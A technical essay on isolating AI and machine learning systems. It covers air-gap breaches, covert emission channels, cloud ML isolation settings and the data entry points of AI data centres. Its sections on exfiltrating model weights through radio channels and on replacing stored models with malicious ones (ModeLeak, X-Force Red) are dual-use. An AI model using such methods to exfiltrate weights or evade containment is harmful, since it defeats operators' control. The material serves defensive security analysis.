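The main example is a terminal in a clinic. The prototype runs a language model with 2 billion weights on the device and gets its data from a satellite receiver that has no transmitter for that channel. A central computer system, the backend, encrypts a patient's data and broadcasts it to the terminal. The patient's phone then shows the terminal's camera an optical code containing the decryption key. The terminal decrypts the data, deletes the key, runs the model and displays the results as another optical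 code, which the phone scans.

Srinivasan and Vasu define two kinds of attacker. The remote attacker can control any computer on any network connected to the clinic, alter any traffic, and operate vendors' compromised computers. They cannot touch the terminal, show anything to its camera, plug anything in, or operate a radio transmitter near its antenna. The physical attacker can do all of these things.

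The proof begins with the attack surface, S, which is the set of interfaces through which an attacker could put data into the terminal or get data out. Srinivasan and Vasu divide it by how close the attacker has to be:

S = S(remote) ∪ S(line of sight) ∪ S(contact).

For an ordinary terminal, S(remote) includes the network card, Wi-Fi and remote management service. The proof covers each interface of the receive-only terminal. An attacker has to touch the USB ports or the case to use them, be near the camera, microphone or screen, and have a radio transmitter to reach the satellite receiver. None of these counts as remote access, so S(remote) is empty for the receive-only terminal.

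A further theorem concerns attacks that spread from machine to machine. It represents the network as a graph, where each networked device is a point and each connection is an arrow. A terminal with no network interface is not on this graph, so no path leads to it, however many other machines the attacker controls. Srinivasan and Vasu conclude that network worms cannot infect the terminal and that it cannot join a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under an attacker's control.

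They state four assumptions:

- Nobody tampered with the terminal's hardware or firmware during manufacture or supply.
- The standard encryption methods it uses are secure.
- The terminal checks a digital signature on all incoming data before processing it, and rejects unsigned data before parsing it, which means before working out its structure and contents.
- The building has suitable physical security.

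They rightly call the signature assumption critical, since the receiver can tell a genuine broadcast from a false one only by its signature.

### How much the proof establishes

The conclusion follows, but mostly because of how Srinivasan and Vasu define their terms. They acknowledge that someone with a high-gain antenna could transmit to the terminal from a significant distance, but they still class this person as a physical attacker because the attack needs radio equipment rather than a network connection. The theorem would therefore hold even if an attacker many kilometres away sent the terminal false packets every day. The system would have to rely on the signature check, rather than distance, to stop them.

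The legitimate transmitter is a more serious problem. Srinivasan and Vasu list several attacks that could arrive through the broadcast channel, including flaws in the packet-decoding software, flaws in the parser, files that expand until they exhaust memory, and poisoned model weights inside an update. They argue that an attacker cannot sign such material without the signing key. They acknowledge that this makes the transmitter's operator a trusted party, and they treat a compromise of the operator as a supply chain threat rather than a remote one.

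But the remote attacker in the paper's definition may operate compromised vendor computers. If the signing system is on a network, that attacker might break into it remotely and send signed packets to the terminal. The attacker may not even need to steal the key, since slipping a malicious file into the signing queue could be enough. According to the proof, such an attack would require "physical compromise of the signing infrastructure", but that is true only if the operator keeps that infrastructure offline and checks everything that goes into it.

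A single malicious signed update could also reach every terminal, because one broadcast can deliver new firmware to all of them. Srinivasan and Vasu nonetheless present their design as a way to eliminate attacks that compromise a whole fleet at once. Recovery from such an update would be slow because a terminal cannot check whether the operator has revoked a key. The operator would have to broadcast the revocation and wait for signs that it had arrived.

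Before it can check a signature, the receiver has to turn a radio signal into bits, correct errors and find where each packet begins. The prototype also reads an address label to decide whether the data is meant for that terminal. All of this code handles data from anyone who can transmit, so a flaw in it could let an attacker in before the signature check runs. Keeping the code small and simple would reduce the risk. Srinivasan and Vasu acknowledge that their proof does not cover software flaws.

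The phone is a different weakness because it is on the internet, shows data to the terminal's camera and carries results away. Malware on the phone could steal the decryption key or the results and send them anywhere. Srinivasan and Vasu describe this key theft and class it as a physical attack because the phone has to be at the terminal, although the person controlling it does not. The backend generates the key and the phone displays it, so the key presumably travels between them over a network, although Srinivasan and Vasu state that it is never on one.

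The theorem about machine-to-machine attacks best fits the satellite version of the design. In another version, data arrives through a hardware diode connected to a port on the terminal. In a directed graph of the network, an inbound diode removes the arrows leading out of the terminal but leaves one leading in. An attacker who takes over the computer that feeds the diode can therefore send data to the terminal.

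In a third version, the terminal has a normal network card instead of one-way hardware, and software rules on the terminal and a firewall block outbound traffic. Srinivasan and Vasu call this "managed IP" and concede that a software flaw or a mistake in the settings could restore the outbound path. They state that their arguments hold for this version as long as the rules work, but the theorem requires a terminal with no network interface. Blocking replies also would not keep out every worm. They name Slammer among the worms their design defeats, but it spread in 2003 through single UDP packets that needed no reply.

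The remaining guarantee is narrower but still useful. If a clinic's terminal has no interface on the clinic's network, an attacker who takes over that network cannot use it to reach the terminal. This holds however badly the clinic runs its network, and an inspector can confirm that the terminal has no such interface by looking at the hardware.

### Controlling the route and controlling the content

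"Isolated" may mean that an attacker cannot exchange messages with a system, that nothing harmful can get in, or that nothing secret can get out. Srinivasan and Vasu's proof is mainly about exchanging messages, but a phrase such as "remote compromise impossibility" suggests that nothing harmful can get in either.

If a diode is a system's only link to the outside, it prevents two-way communication whichever way it points. An outward-pointing diode keeps out harmful content but does not prevent leaks. An inward-pointing diode prevents leaks through the link, but an organisation that uses one to receive data needs other measures to control what the data contains.

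Even an air gap does not remove the need to inspect incoming data. The Australian Signals Directorate's rules for data carried in by hand apply at every classification level up to TOP SECRET. They require staff to scan the data for malicious and active content, such as programs hidden in documents, and to quarantine anything that fails until someone has reviewed it.

A digital signature controls content only indirectly. It shows that the holder of a key approved the data and that nobody has changed it since. If the backend signs a patient record that somebody falsified a week earlier, the signature will still be valid. In Biba's terms, the record is no more trustworthy than the least trusted step in its history, and signing it does not raise its integrity level. This matters more for a learning system than for most software, because its data often comes from many sources that the signer does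 not control.

Leaks need separate attention because an inbound diode does not stop an employee from photographing a screen or malware from signalling through heat or radio emissions. The diode also does not help if the system can deliver its answers another way, as the clinic's terminal does through the phone.

### Attacking without a return channel

An attacker who gets malicious software into a system can still do a lot of damage without receiving any data from it. The software can delete data, alter model weights or stop the system from working. The attacker can program it to act on a set date or when a sensor reaches a certain value. A backdoor in a model can also work without contact with the attacker, because the input that triggers it can arrive with the ordinary data.

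The direction of the link determines what the attacker loses. If the only link is inbound, malware cannot send out stolen files or report whether it is working. It might still receive new instructions if the attacker can get them into the incoming data, so Srinivasan and Vasu's claim that their terminal cannot receive an attacker's instructions is too strong if the attacker controls the broadcast. If the only link is outbound, malware that arrived on a USB drive could send out everything it found, but nobody could send it instructions through the link.

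The loss of feedback makes an attack much less reliable. Suppose a target runs one of 20 equally likely versions of a program, each of which needs a different exploit, and every wrong attempt has a 10% chance of permanently crashing the program. With replies, the attacker can ask for the version number and send the right exploit. Without replies, the attacker has to send all 20 in turn, and succeeds only if no wrong exploit crashes the program before the right one arrives. The chance of success is the average of 0.9ᵏ for *k* from 0 to 19, or about 44%. Each failed attempt also gives the defenders a chance to notice the attack.

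Attackers can make up for some of this by preparing better. If the target is one of thousands of identical terminals, an attacker who obtains one can rehearse on it until the attack works. If a model's weights are public, the attacker can test malicious inputs on a private copy.

An attacker may also get feedback by other routes. They can learn of a power cut from the news, and an order for a replacement bearing may show that a false forecast worked. A model that answers outside users gives an attacker feedback in normal use, since anyone who can query it can find out whether a backdoor is active. Its answers could also carry stolen data out a little at a time, which is one reason to limit how much data can leave even through an approved channel.

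## How have attackers crossed air gaps?

Attackers have mostly crossed air gaps using USB drives carried by the isolated network's own staff. A drive can bring malware in on one trip and take stolen files out on the next, which gives the attacker the return channel that an air gap is meant to remove.

### Worms on flash drives

In 2008 Agent.BTZ, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers), spread through US military networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the worm on a flash drive, which someone plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reports that Lynn considered it the most significant breach ever of US military computers. According to the US Center for Homeland Defense and Security (CHDS), Lynn also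 said that someone had used a flash drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one.

The Agent.btz worm wrote a file to every flash drive plugged into an infected computer. Securelist's *Agent.btz*, a Kaspersky analysis, explains that the file held details of the computer and logs of the worm's activity, in case the worm could not reach its operators over the internet. If someone then plugged the drive into another infected computer, the worm copied the file onto that computer. Red October, a later espionage campaign, searched flash drives for these files, so its operators may have obtained data from networks they had never attacked.

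The worm was detected because it tried to use the network. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) describes a program "beaconing" from inside the classified network, or repeatedly trying to send coded messages back to its creator. A team at the National Security Agency then identified it. Malware that relied only on the drives would have sent no such signal.

It is unclear what the attackers got. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) quotes an officer who worked on the clean-up and did not know how much information the worm had collected or whether any of it had left the network. Some of those involved doubted that a foreign government was responsible. The clean-up took nearly 14 months, and the Pentagon banned thumb drives for 15 months.

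Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, targeted the equipment controlling uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It carried its instructions with it and did not need to send anything back. When it found the particular Siemens controllers it was written for, it changed the speed of the centrifuges. Its code also included a routine for replaying recorded normal readings to the control system. A failure-prediction model like the one in the turbine example would have received the same false readings, with or without a diode.

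Stuxnet got into some computers through a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, which let the worm run without anyone opening it. ESET (2021), a security company, calls this the most famous flaw of its kind. Stuxnet tried to contact two servers from computers with internet access, but the sabotage did not depend on a reply. A Belarusian antivirus company found the worm while investigating a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. By then the worm had spread far beyond its target.

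### Drives that relay commands

More recent tools have used the drive to carry commands as well as stolen data. In 2024, ESET described how a group called GoldenJackal attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus, beginning in August 2019. ESET reconstructed the attack as follows:

1. Malware on an internet-connected PC copies itself to a USB drive, probably disguised as a folder.
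2. Someone plugs the drive into an isolated PC and opens the false folder. The malware installs itself and writes a description of the PC to the drive.
3. Back at the connected PC, the malware sends this description to the attackers' server, which returns programs to run on the isolated one.
4. When the drive next enters the isolated PC, the malware runs those programs without any action by the user.
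5. The drive takes stolen files back to the connected PC, which sends them to the attackers.

The drive therefore has to go in and come out twice before the attackers receive any files. If staff made one round trip a week, that would take about two weeks.

Parts of this sequence are inferred, because ESET did not find the program that first copied the malware to the drive or the one that copied files off the isolated PC. It did find a program on the connected PC that collected files from drives and sent them out. That program looked for office documents, images, encryption keys, certificates and settings for private network connections.

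ESET discovered the 2019 embassy attack only after finding an unfamiliar set of tools at a government organisation in the European Union in May 2022. One tool resembled some that Kaspersky had already linked to GoldenJackal, which led ESET to the embassy attack. The European campaign continued until March 2024. Its tools also collected files from USB drives and spread through them, but ESET notes that the main tool for spreading was not built specifically for isolated systems. The evidence that the group crossed an air gap is therefore stronger for the embassy.

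A North Korean group, APT37, has since built a similar relay. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. The attack starts when a victim opens a malicious shortcut, which installs malware while displaying an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article. One component then hides commands on USB drives and collects the results when the drives return. Another hides the files on a drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so anyone who tries to open a document on a new computer infects that computer.

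Park does not name a victim or an isolated network that the group entered, so this is evidence of what the tools can do rather than of a successful theft. A file that the malware needs to infect new computers was also empty in the version Park examined. Park thinks the operators would fill it in later, by hand or by sending a command.

### What the known tools have in common

In a 2021 survey, ESET counted 17 malware frameworks (sets of tools that work together) for attacking air-gapped networks. ESET reports that all 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap, although it writes "practically all" in one place. All 17 attacked Windows computers and had some espionage function, and at least one could also carry out sabotage. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcuts or Windows' autorun feature, which starts a program when someone inserts a drive.

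About half of the frameworks could only send data out. Their operators had to decide in advance which files to steal and could not correct a mistake. Most of the rest accepted only a few simple commands. In some cases the attackers apparently had a person on site to prepare the drive and run the malware, so the attack involved no internet-connected computer.

ESET's count of 17 frameworks includes three known only from the Vault 7 leak of CIA documents, and ESET had no samples of them. Adding GoldenJackal's embassy tools and APT37's tools would bring the total to at least 19. ESET counted only malware that had a way to get information from the isolated system to the attacker, which would exclude malware that did damage without reporting back, however it entered. The survey is therefore good evidence of how spies get data out, but weaker evidence of how saboteurs get malware in. Malware can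 also enter inside an approved software update, as it did in the SolarWinds compromise of 2020.

The advice to keep isolated computers up to date is sounder. Dorais-Joncas, who co-wrote the survey, told Dark Reading in *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* that many of the frameworks used flaws that already had fixes. Updates would have forced the attackers to find new flaws or use less effective methods. However, the updates also have to cross the air gap, often on the same kind of USB drive that the attacks used.

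### Signals from an isolated computer

A computer with no network connection still gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves. Malware can vary these to send data to a receiver nearby. The malware must already be on the computer, so this kind of covert channel only helps an attacker get data out. It matters most where drives or data can go in but not out, as with an inbound diode.

*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) describes a channel that carried only 0.2 to 1 bit per second. Malware with administrator rights changes the power state of a USB device, and a receiver reads the changes from a phone's charging status or a mouse's light. The changes can set off notifications or interrupt the device, so someone at the computer might notice.

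Radio from video cables is much faster. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) reports a channel that can be picked up by commercial LoRa receivers, which many organisations use to collect data from low-power sensors. It reached 87.5 metres or 21,600 bits per second, but not both at once. *TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went much further. Its malware, which needs no administrator rights, alters the cable's radio emissions by making changes to the picture on the screen that none of 50 volunteers could see.

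Zhang and colleagues measured a peak rate of 8.1 million bits per second with the antenna 20 metres away. They also report a range of 208 metres, but at that distance they showed only that a complete packet could be recovered. When they sent a real 10-megabyte file over 10 metres, it arrived intact in 41.6 seconds, a rate of about 2 million bits per second. A 30-centimetre concrete wall made little difference at 10 metres.

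### Keys and model weights

At 1,000 bits per second, sending one terabyte (TB) of model weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take about 250 years, while sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second.

The table applies the same calculation to other channels. The rates and distances are laboratory results, mostly from Zhang and colleagues' comparison of earlier work. The times assume the channel runs continuously without errors.

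| Signal | Bits per second | Distance | 256-bit key | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from a processor | 0.002 | 0.4 m | 36 hours | 127 million years |
| USB power changes | 1 | Within sight | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| Sound from a speaker | 20 | 19.7 m | 13 seconds | 13,000 years |
| Current on a power line | 1,000 | 2 m | 0.26 seconds | 250 years |
| Keyboard lights | 3,330 | 9 m | 0.08 seconds | 76 years |
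| Radio from a video cable (2025) | 21,600 | Up to 87.5 m, but not at this rate | 0.01 seconds | 12 years |
| Radio from memory chips | 300,000 | 3 m | Under 1 millisecond | 10 months |
| Radio from a video cable (2026) | 8,100,000 | 20 m | Under 1 millisecond | 11 days |

The 2026 result weakens the claim, reasonable until recently, that these channels could leak keys but not large models. At the rate Zhang and colleagues achieved with a real file, leaking the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier transfer example would take about six and a half days and leaking 1 TB would take 46 days, either of which a patient attacker might accept.

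The attack would still be difficult. The malware stops sending whenever someone uses the computer, so if the computer is idle for 16 hours a day, sending the data takes 69 days instead of 46. The attacker has to keep an antenna within about 10 metres throughout. The computer also needs access to the weights and a monitor that is switched on, but the servers that store and run large models usually have no monitor. Operators can make the attack harder by keeping the weights off any workstation with a monitor.

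Small secrets are in much more danger. An attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup disk, needs only the key. A stolen signing key could let an attacker approve a malicious model update. A password that works only inside the isolated network is less useful, because the attacker still has to get in to use it. Training code falls between keys and weights in size. Ten megabytes of it would take 22 hours to send at 1,000 bits per second, but less than a minute over the 2026 channel.

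A pocket-sized drive is still a greater threat to the weights themselves than any of these signals. Copying 1 TB to it at 100 megabytes per second takes under three hours.

### Shielding

Military and intelligence agencies have long treated emissions as a security risk. The standards that limit them, usually called TEMPEST, rely on shielded equipment, shielded rooms and distance from places an outsider could reach. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 shielded commercial video cables, and every one still leaked a usable signal at 20 metres.

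They then wrapped a cable in extra shielding. The best material, a tinned copper braid, cut the share of bits that arrived correctly from about 99% to 91%. Error correction can make up for this at the cost of speed. If errors are independent and a fraction *p* of bits arrive wrong, the highest possible rate of reliable transmission, as a share of the raw rate, is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

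This is 93% for the ordinary cable and 56% for the one wrapped in braid, so the braid would cut the attacker's best rate by about 40%. That makes little difference to the theft of a key. Zhang and colleagues suggest using optical fibre for the video link instead, because fibre does not give off the radio signal. They did not test a fully shielded room, which should block far more than a wrapped cable.

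Shielding also doesn't stop channels that use light or a phone on a charging cable. Covering windows and banning phones would help, and Choi and colleagues recommend monitoring changes in USB power and device state.

### Air gaps that did not exist

Some isolation failures happen because the network never had an air gap. This is partly true of the Agent.BTZ infection. Shachtman reports that the military's secret and top secret networks had very limited connections to the public internet, so by the strict definition they were not air-gapped. Without those connections, the worm's signals could not have reached its operators.

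An organisation can also have a connection it has forgotten or does not know about. In January 2003, the Slammer worm entered the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's link that bypassed the plant's firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, although the reactor was already shut down. The plant relied on a firewall rather than an air gap, but an unrecorded link would defeat either.

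A maintenance laptop can cause both kinds of failure. If a technician uses it on the internet one day and on the isolated network the next, it crosses a real air gap. If its mobile data connection is on while it is plugged into the isolated network, there is no air gap during that time. The same is true of a computer with a forgotten Wi-Fi card.

Controls on USB drives do not help with hidden connections. To find those, an organisation has to know what equipment it has and check it for links and radios. Even counting the equipment can be difficult. During the Agent.BTZ clean-up, General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month.

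### What the lack of reports can show

There appears to be no public report of an attacker making a hardware diode carry data backwards. The main reason to trust that a diode is one-way is still its construction. The lack of reports is weak further evidence, because few organisations use diodes and those that do often have reasons to keep a breach secret. The US government kept the 2008 intrusion classified for nearly two years. An attacker would also usually find it easier to go around the diode with a USB drive.

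Reports of attacks on air-gapped networks tend to arrive late. ESET found that several of the frameworks in its survey were active for many years before anyone exposed them. One cause, according to ESET, is that security companies find new malware through data their products send back, and isolated computers send none. The survey itself missed the tools GoldenJackal used against an embassy, which had already been in use for more than two years.

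ESET found no confirmed use of heat, sound, light or radio to get data out of an air-gapped network, although there had been unconfirmed claims. USB drives work well enough that attackers may never have needed anything else. But USB attacks are also easier for researchers to discover, because they usually pass through an internet-connected PC, where antivirus software may detect them. Malware that sends a key by radio to an antenna outside the building may leave traces only on the isolated computer, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has done it.

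## How isolated can a cloud-hosted learning system be?

The turbine model runs on a cloud provider's computers, so the power plant can't isolate it by unplugging a cable. The plant's engineers have to choose from the arrangements that providers offer. In order of increasing isolation, these are a public endpoint, a private endpoint, jobs with no outbound network access, and a cloud region disconnected from the internet. An endpoint is an address to which other programs send requests.

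Even a well-isolated model depends on services that the cloud provider runs. The control plane, a set of management services, lets the provider or customer configure and run cloud resources. An identity service checks who is making a request and what they may do. Object storage holds data sets and finished models, and name resolution turns a service's name into a numerical network address. The provider also maintains the underlying computers.

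### Public and private endpoints

Google's machine learning platform, formerly Vertex AI and now Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, has public endpoints by default. Google Cloud states that its interfaces are reachable from the internet but require permission from the identity service to use. This lets an engineer retrain the turbine model from home, but it also lets an attacker do so with the engineer's stolen credentials.

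A private endpoint gives the service an address inside the customer's network, so the forwarding computer on the plant's business network could send readings to the cloud without using the public internet. But the public address still works until the customer places the platform inside a service perimeter, a set of rules that rejects outside requests unless they come from an approved source. The perimeter also stops training data, models and prediction requests from leaving.

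For some of the platform's services, Google closes the internet route by removing the default route from the network where the service runs and changing the DNS records so that the names of Google's services resolve to four restricted addresses. DNS lookups that still reach the internet can leak data, because a program can put stolen data into the names it looks up.

Some private connections let the provider's network access the customer's. Google Cloud, for example, offers an interface through which its platform can open connections to a customer's cloud network, offices or other clouds. If the power plant allowed this, an attacker who controlled the cloud model might reach the forwarding computer, but the diode would still keep them out of the plant's control network.

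### Jobs with no outbound access

The next step is to restrict the code that trains or runs the model. On SageMaker, the machine learning service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), this code runs in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. According to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026), containers can reach the internet by default, so a malicious library could send the customer's data to an attacker. A setting called network isolation blocks all outbound calls from the container, even to AWS storage, and gives it no AWS credentials. If a training job uses several machines, their containers can communicate only with each other.

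The job still needs data, and AWS explains that its own processes on the same machine download it and make it available to the container. They also send out logs and measurements, and SageMaker uploads the finished model using permissions the customer has granted. The container is therefore like an air-gapped computer, except that the provider's software, rather than staff, carries files in and out. Malicious code in the container can't contact its author directly, but it can produce a bad model or write stolen data to a log, and AWS's processes will carry either one out.

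Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning instead offers a list of approved destinations. *Workspace Managed Virtual Network Isolation* lists seven groups of Microsoft services that are approved automatically, including those for identity, resource management, software images and monitoring. An inbound rule lets the Azure Machine Learning service connect to the customer's computers. Storage and the vault that holds secret keys get private endpoints. Microsoft warns that any outbound rule the customer adds may increase the risk of data theft. One reason is that the attacker may also be a customer of an approved service.

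Training jobs often download Python packages from a public repository when they start, and these downloads fail inside Google's perimeter because it blocks internet access. The team has to build the packages into the container beforehand or keep copies in a private repository. This takes more effort, but it lets someone check the packages before they run.

Isolation settings are easy to get wrong. AWS's *Network management* warns that network settings for SageMaker Studio, where engineers write and launch their code, do not carry over to the training jobs they launch from it, so they have to set isolation for each job. On Google's platform, an AI agent that a customer deploys before setting up the perimeter keeps its internet access afterwards. Azure makes it harder to undo isolation by mistake, because a workspace that allows only approved destinations cannot be switched back to open internet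 access.

Checking a cloud system's isolation is harder than inspecting a data diode's cabling, because an auditor has to read the settings for every job and endpoint, trust that the provider's software enforces them, and check again after any change.

### Disconnected regions

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider runs as a unit. Some governments use regions that are separate from the provider's public cloud. AWS describes the Top Secret region it launched in 2014 as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work, and it added a Secret region in 2017.

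In June 2026, Amazon opened its Secret cloud to US defence contractors, who can now run their classified projects there, including machine learning and generative AI. Contractors connect from their existing secure facilities over private, dedicated links. Amazon reports that a new classified environment takes days to set up, compared with months for a contractor to buy and install its own equipment. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to use the service.

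An "air-gapped" cloud region has no link to the internet or to less trusted networks, but customers still need a network connection to use it remotely. An attacker who got malware into a contractor's classified network, perhaps on a USB drive, might be able to reach that contractor's part of the region. Customers also share the region's control plane and storage systems, and AWS, which manages the underlying infrastructure, needs a way to bring in new software.

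An agency can avoid sharing equipment with other customers by running the system on its own. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that lets US agencies run NVIDIA's open models on isolated infrastructure. The agencies can train the models on their own data, refine them with feedback from daily operations, and keep the resulting weights. Because the models learn on that infrastructure, the agency doesn't have to send its data to a model developer. The original models and the Palantir software that manages them still come from outside.

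The table shows what remains shared or reachable in each arrangement. The entries for a disconnected region are partly inferred from how such a region has to work.

| Arrangement | Control plane and identity | Object storage | Name resolution | Provider maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public endpoint | Reachable from the internet with valid credentials | Usually reachable with valid credentials | Public names lead to public addresses | Provider manages the shared computers |
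| Private endpoint | Still reachable from the internet unless a separate rule blocks it | Can have its own private endpoint | Private records lead to internal addresses | Unchanged |
| Job with no outbound access | Out of the job's reach, but open to users with credentials | Provider's processes copy data in and results out | The job cannot use it to reach outside services | Provider's processes run on the same machine as the job |
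| Disconnected region | Reachable from connected customer networks | Shared by the region's customers | The region needs its own service | Provider manages the region and brings in updates |

### Where data enters an AI data centre

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations. NIST released the draft, SP 800-239, for comment in July. It divides both kinds of facility into four zones. The computing zone runs the jobs, the storage zone holds the data, the management zone configures and monitors the equipment, and the access zone connects the facility to outside networks.

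On a supercomputer, the access zone checks the identity of users and administrators, gives them ways to submit work and view results, and transfers data. An AI data centre's access zone must also handle requests from applications that use its models. An AI gateway receives these requests, sends them to suitable servers, limits how many each user can make, and may filter the requests and the answers. The storage zone also fetches outside data sets and shares its own through an interface in the access zone.

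A cloud-hosted learning system may keep exchanging data with other systems for as long as it is in use. A language model may look up company documents or a live database before answering a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Some models learn continuously from streams of new data. Dedicated computers called data transfer nodes move large volumes of data between outside storage and the data centre's own storage. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that high-security sites could limit how fast data passes through these nodes, which would slow the theft of a large model.

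In the turbine example, readings would enter through the access zone and go to the storage zone. The computing zone would turn them into features, train the model and make forecasts. The forecasts would leave through the access zone, where engineers would also log in to manage the system. The access zone would therefore handle the readings, the forecasts and the engineers' commands, although the provider can put each on separate equipment.

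Requests to an AI model are also harder to check than most requests to a database. Ordinary software can check whether a user may open a particular record or run a particular function. A request to a language model may be a long passage of free text, and its wording may make it harmful. Acceptable questions can also be used in a distillation attack, where an attacker sends the model many of them and trains a copy on the answers. Network isolation does not stop this if the attacker is an approved user.

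Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging requests and responses as a first step towards detecting such attacks. Google's platform does not offer this logging inside a service perimeter, one of the isolation measures above, so a customer who wants both has to record the exchanges in its own application.

The provider can reach the hardware through the management zone, which the customer's network settings don't control. Each server typically contains a baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators remotely restart the machine, change its start-up settings and replace its firmware. The controller works independently of the server's operating system, so an attacker who takes it over may keep access even after all the server's software is reinstalled. Guo and Tomlinson note that researchers have found several serious flaws in these controllers. One defence is confidential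 computing, in which the server's processor keeps a customer's data encrypted and isolated from the operating system and the data centre's operators while working on it.

The draft surveys threats and gives general recommendations, but it does not measure how well any defence works. It covers only the computing environment, leaving the building, its power and cooling, and its staff to separate work. Guo and Tomlinson find that no established standards exist specifically for AI data centre security, so a customer can't yet ask a provider to meet one. Proposals to isolate model weights in an inner network go further than this draft.

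### Reaching models through management functions

Two groups of security researchers have shown that an attacker may not need to break through any of these network barriers if the platform's own functions can reach the model.

Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes two attacks that the company's Unit 42 team carried out on Vertex AI in its own test project. The first required only permission to create custom jobs, which are programs that users run on the platform to train or adjust models. The platform ran the team's job under a different identity with much wider permissions, which let the team read, write and delete everything in the project's object storage and read all the tables in its main database service. The team also downloaded some of Google's internal software images but could not tell how sensitive they were.

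The second attack assumed that a victim had deployed a malicious model, perhaps after downloading it from a public repository. The platform gave the running model read-only access to other resources that served the same project. The researchers used this access to copy every other model deployed in the project. They also copied the adapters of fine-tuned language models, the extra weights produced by training on a customer's own data. Google's console doesn't let users export these models.

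Google has fixed both problems. The attacks worked because the platform had to run customers' code near their data and gave that code an identity with too much access. Blocking outbound connections would have made the attacks harder, since the researchers controlled their code from an outside computer. But the identity in the first attack could also write to storage, so malicious code might have altered training data without an outbound connection.

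Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that IBM's X-Force Red team has used in authorised security tests for its clients. The attacks begin with stolen credentials, obtained for instance by tricking an employee or finding a key in a public code repository. The table lists the main cases on SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning.

| Access at the start | Result |
|---|---|
| Read-only access to SageMaker and its object storage | Copies of the registered models |
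| Read-only access to SageMaker, with permission to change its object storage | A stored model replaced by a malicious one, which gives control of the endpoint that runs it |
| Administrator access to SageMaker | Control of a cloud computer that engineers use to write code |
| Access to the company's code repository | Control of the SageMaker computer that runs the altered training code |
| A data scientist's Azure login token | A stored model replaced by a malicious one, with the same result as on SageMaker |

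The attacker used an authorised user's credentials and the services worked as designed, so Hawkins reports no flaw for Amazon or Microsoft to fix. Hawkins recommends that organisations treat data scientists' accounts as highly sensitive, require a second proof of identity at login, and restrict which network addresses can reach model storage. Hawkins also recommends checking whether anyone has altered a stored model and looking for accounts that list, download and then replace models within a day.

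SageMaker's network isolation would only partly protect the turbine model from these attacks. An attacker with write access to storage could replace the model while it was not running, and AWS's own processes would then load the replacement into the isolated container. Any malicious program in the replacement could not connect to the attacker, but the replacement could still send false forecasts to the maintenance planner. Network isolation also would not stop an attacker from copying the model from storage, because that does not involve the container.

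These demonstrations start from a permission, a credential or a victim's mistake, but attackers may also exploit flaws in the control plane, from which administrators manage the rest of the system. In November 2026, Stone and Satter reported an intrusion that could put tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, 2026). Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, cites a source who said that the intruders exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane. Contractors reportedly discovered the breach while fixing a vulnerability. The US Defense Department has not confirmed it, and a senior official declined to comment, so the account may change.

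### Sending predictions back to the plant

So far, the turbine model's forecasts have gone to a human planner. Suppose the company now sends them back into the plant, where the control system automatically reduces the load on any turbine that the model predicts will fail. This creates a closed loop in which the readings affect the forecasts, and the forecasts affect the turbines that produce the next readings.

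The outbound diode still works, but the forecasts need an inbound path, so the cloud can now affect the turbines. The plant therefore depends on the integrity of the cloud model and of everything that can change it. In Biba's terms, the control system is reading from a less trusted source. An attacker who steals a data scientist's credentials could slow the turbines without breaking into the control network.

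Even a guard that accepts only a turbine number and a probability would pass a false probability. In a plant with four 100-megawatt turbines, the control system might halve a turbine's output when its forecast risk exceeds 80%. An attacker who sends a forecast of 90% for every turbine could then remove 200 megawatts at once.

The plant can limit the damage with a rule inside its own control network. If the control system may reduce only one turbine at a time, and by no more than 20%, a false forecast can cut output by at most 20 megawatts. The attacker could instead send low forecasts to hide a real fault. To guard against that, the plant should keep its existing protection, which shuts a turbine down when its own sensors detect dangerous vibration, and the model should not be able to override it.

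Acting automatically on a model's warnings can cause trouble even without an attacker. Suppose 1% of turbines fail in a given month, and the model flags 90% of those but also 5% of healthy turbines. Out of 1,000 turbines, it would flag nine of the 10 that will fail and about 50 of the 990 healthy ones. About 85% of the warnings would be false, so a control system that slowed every flagged turbine would mostly be slowing healthy ones. A few extra false warnings from an attacker would be hard to notice.

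The loop also makes the model harder to retrain. If the control system slows a turbine after a warning and the turbine doesn't fail, engineers can't easily tell whether the warning was wrong or the lighter load prevented the failure. New training data reflects the model's earlier decisions, so an attacker who changes those decisions can also influence later training.

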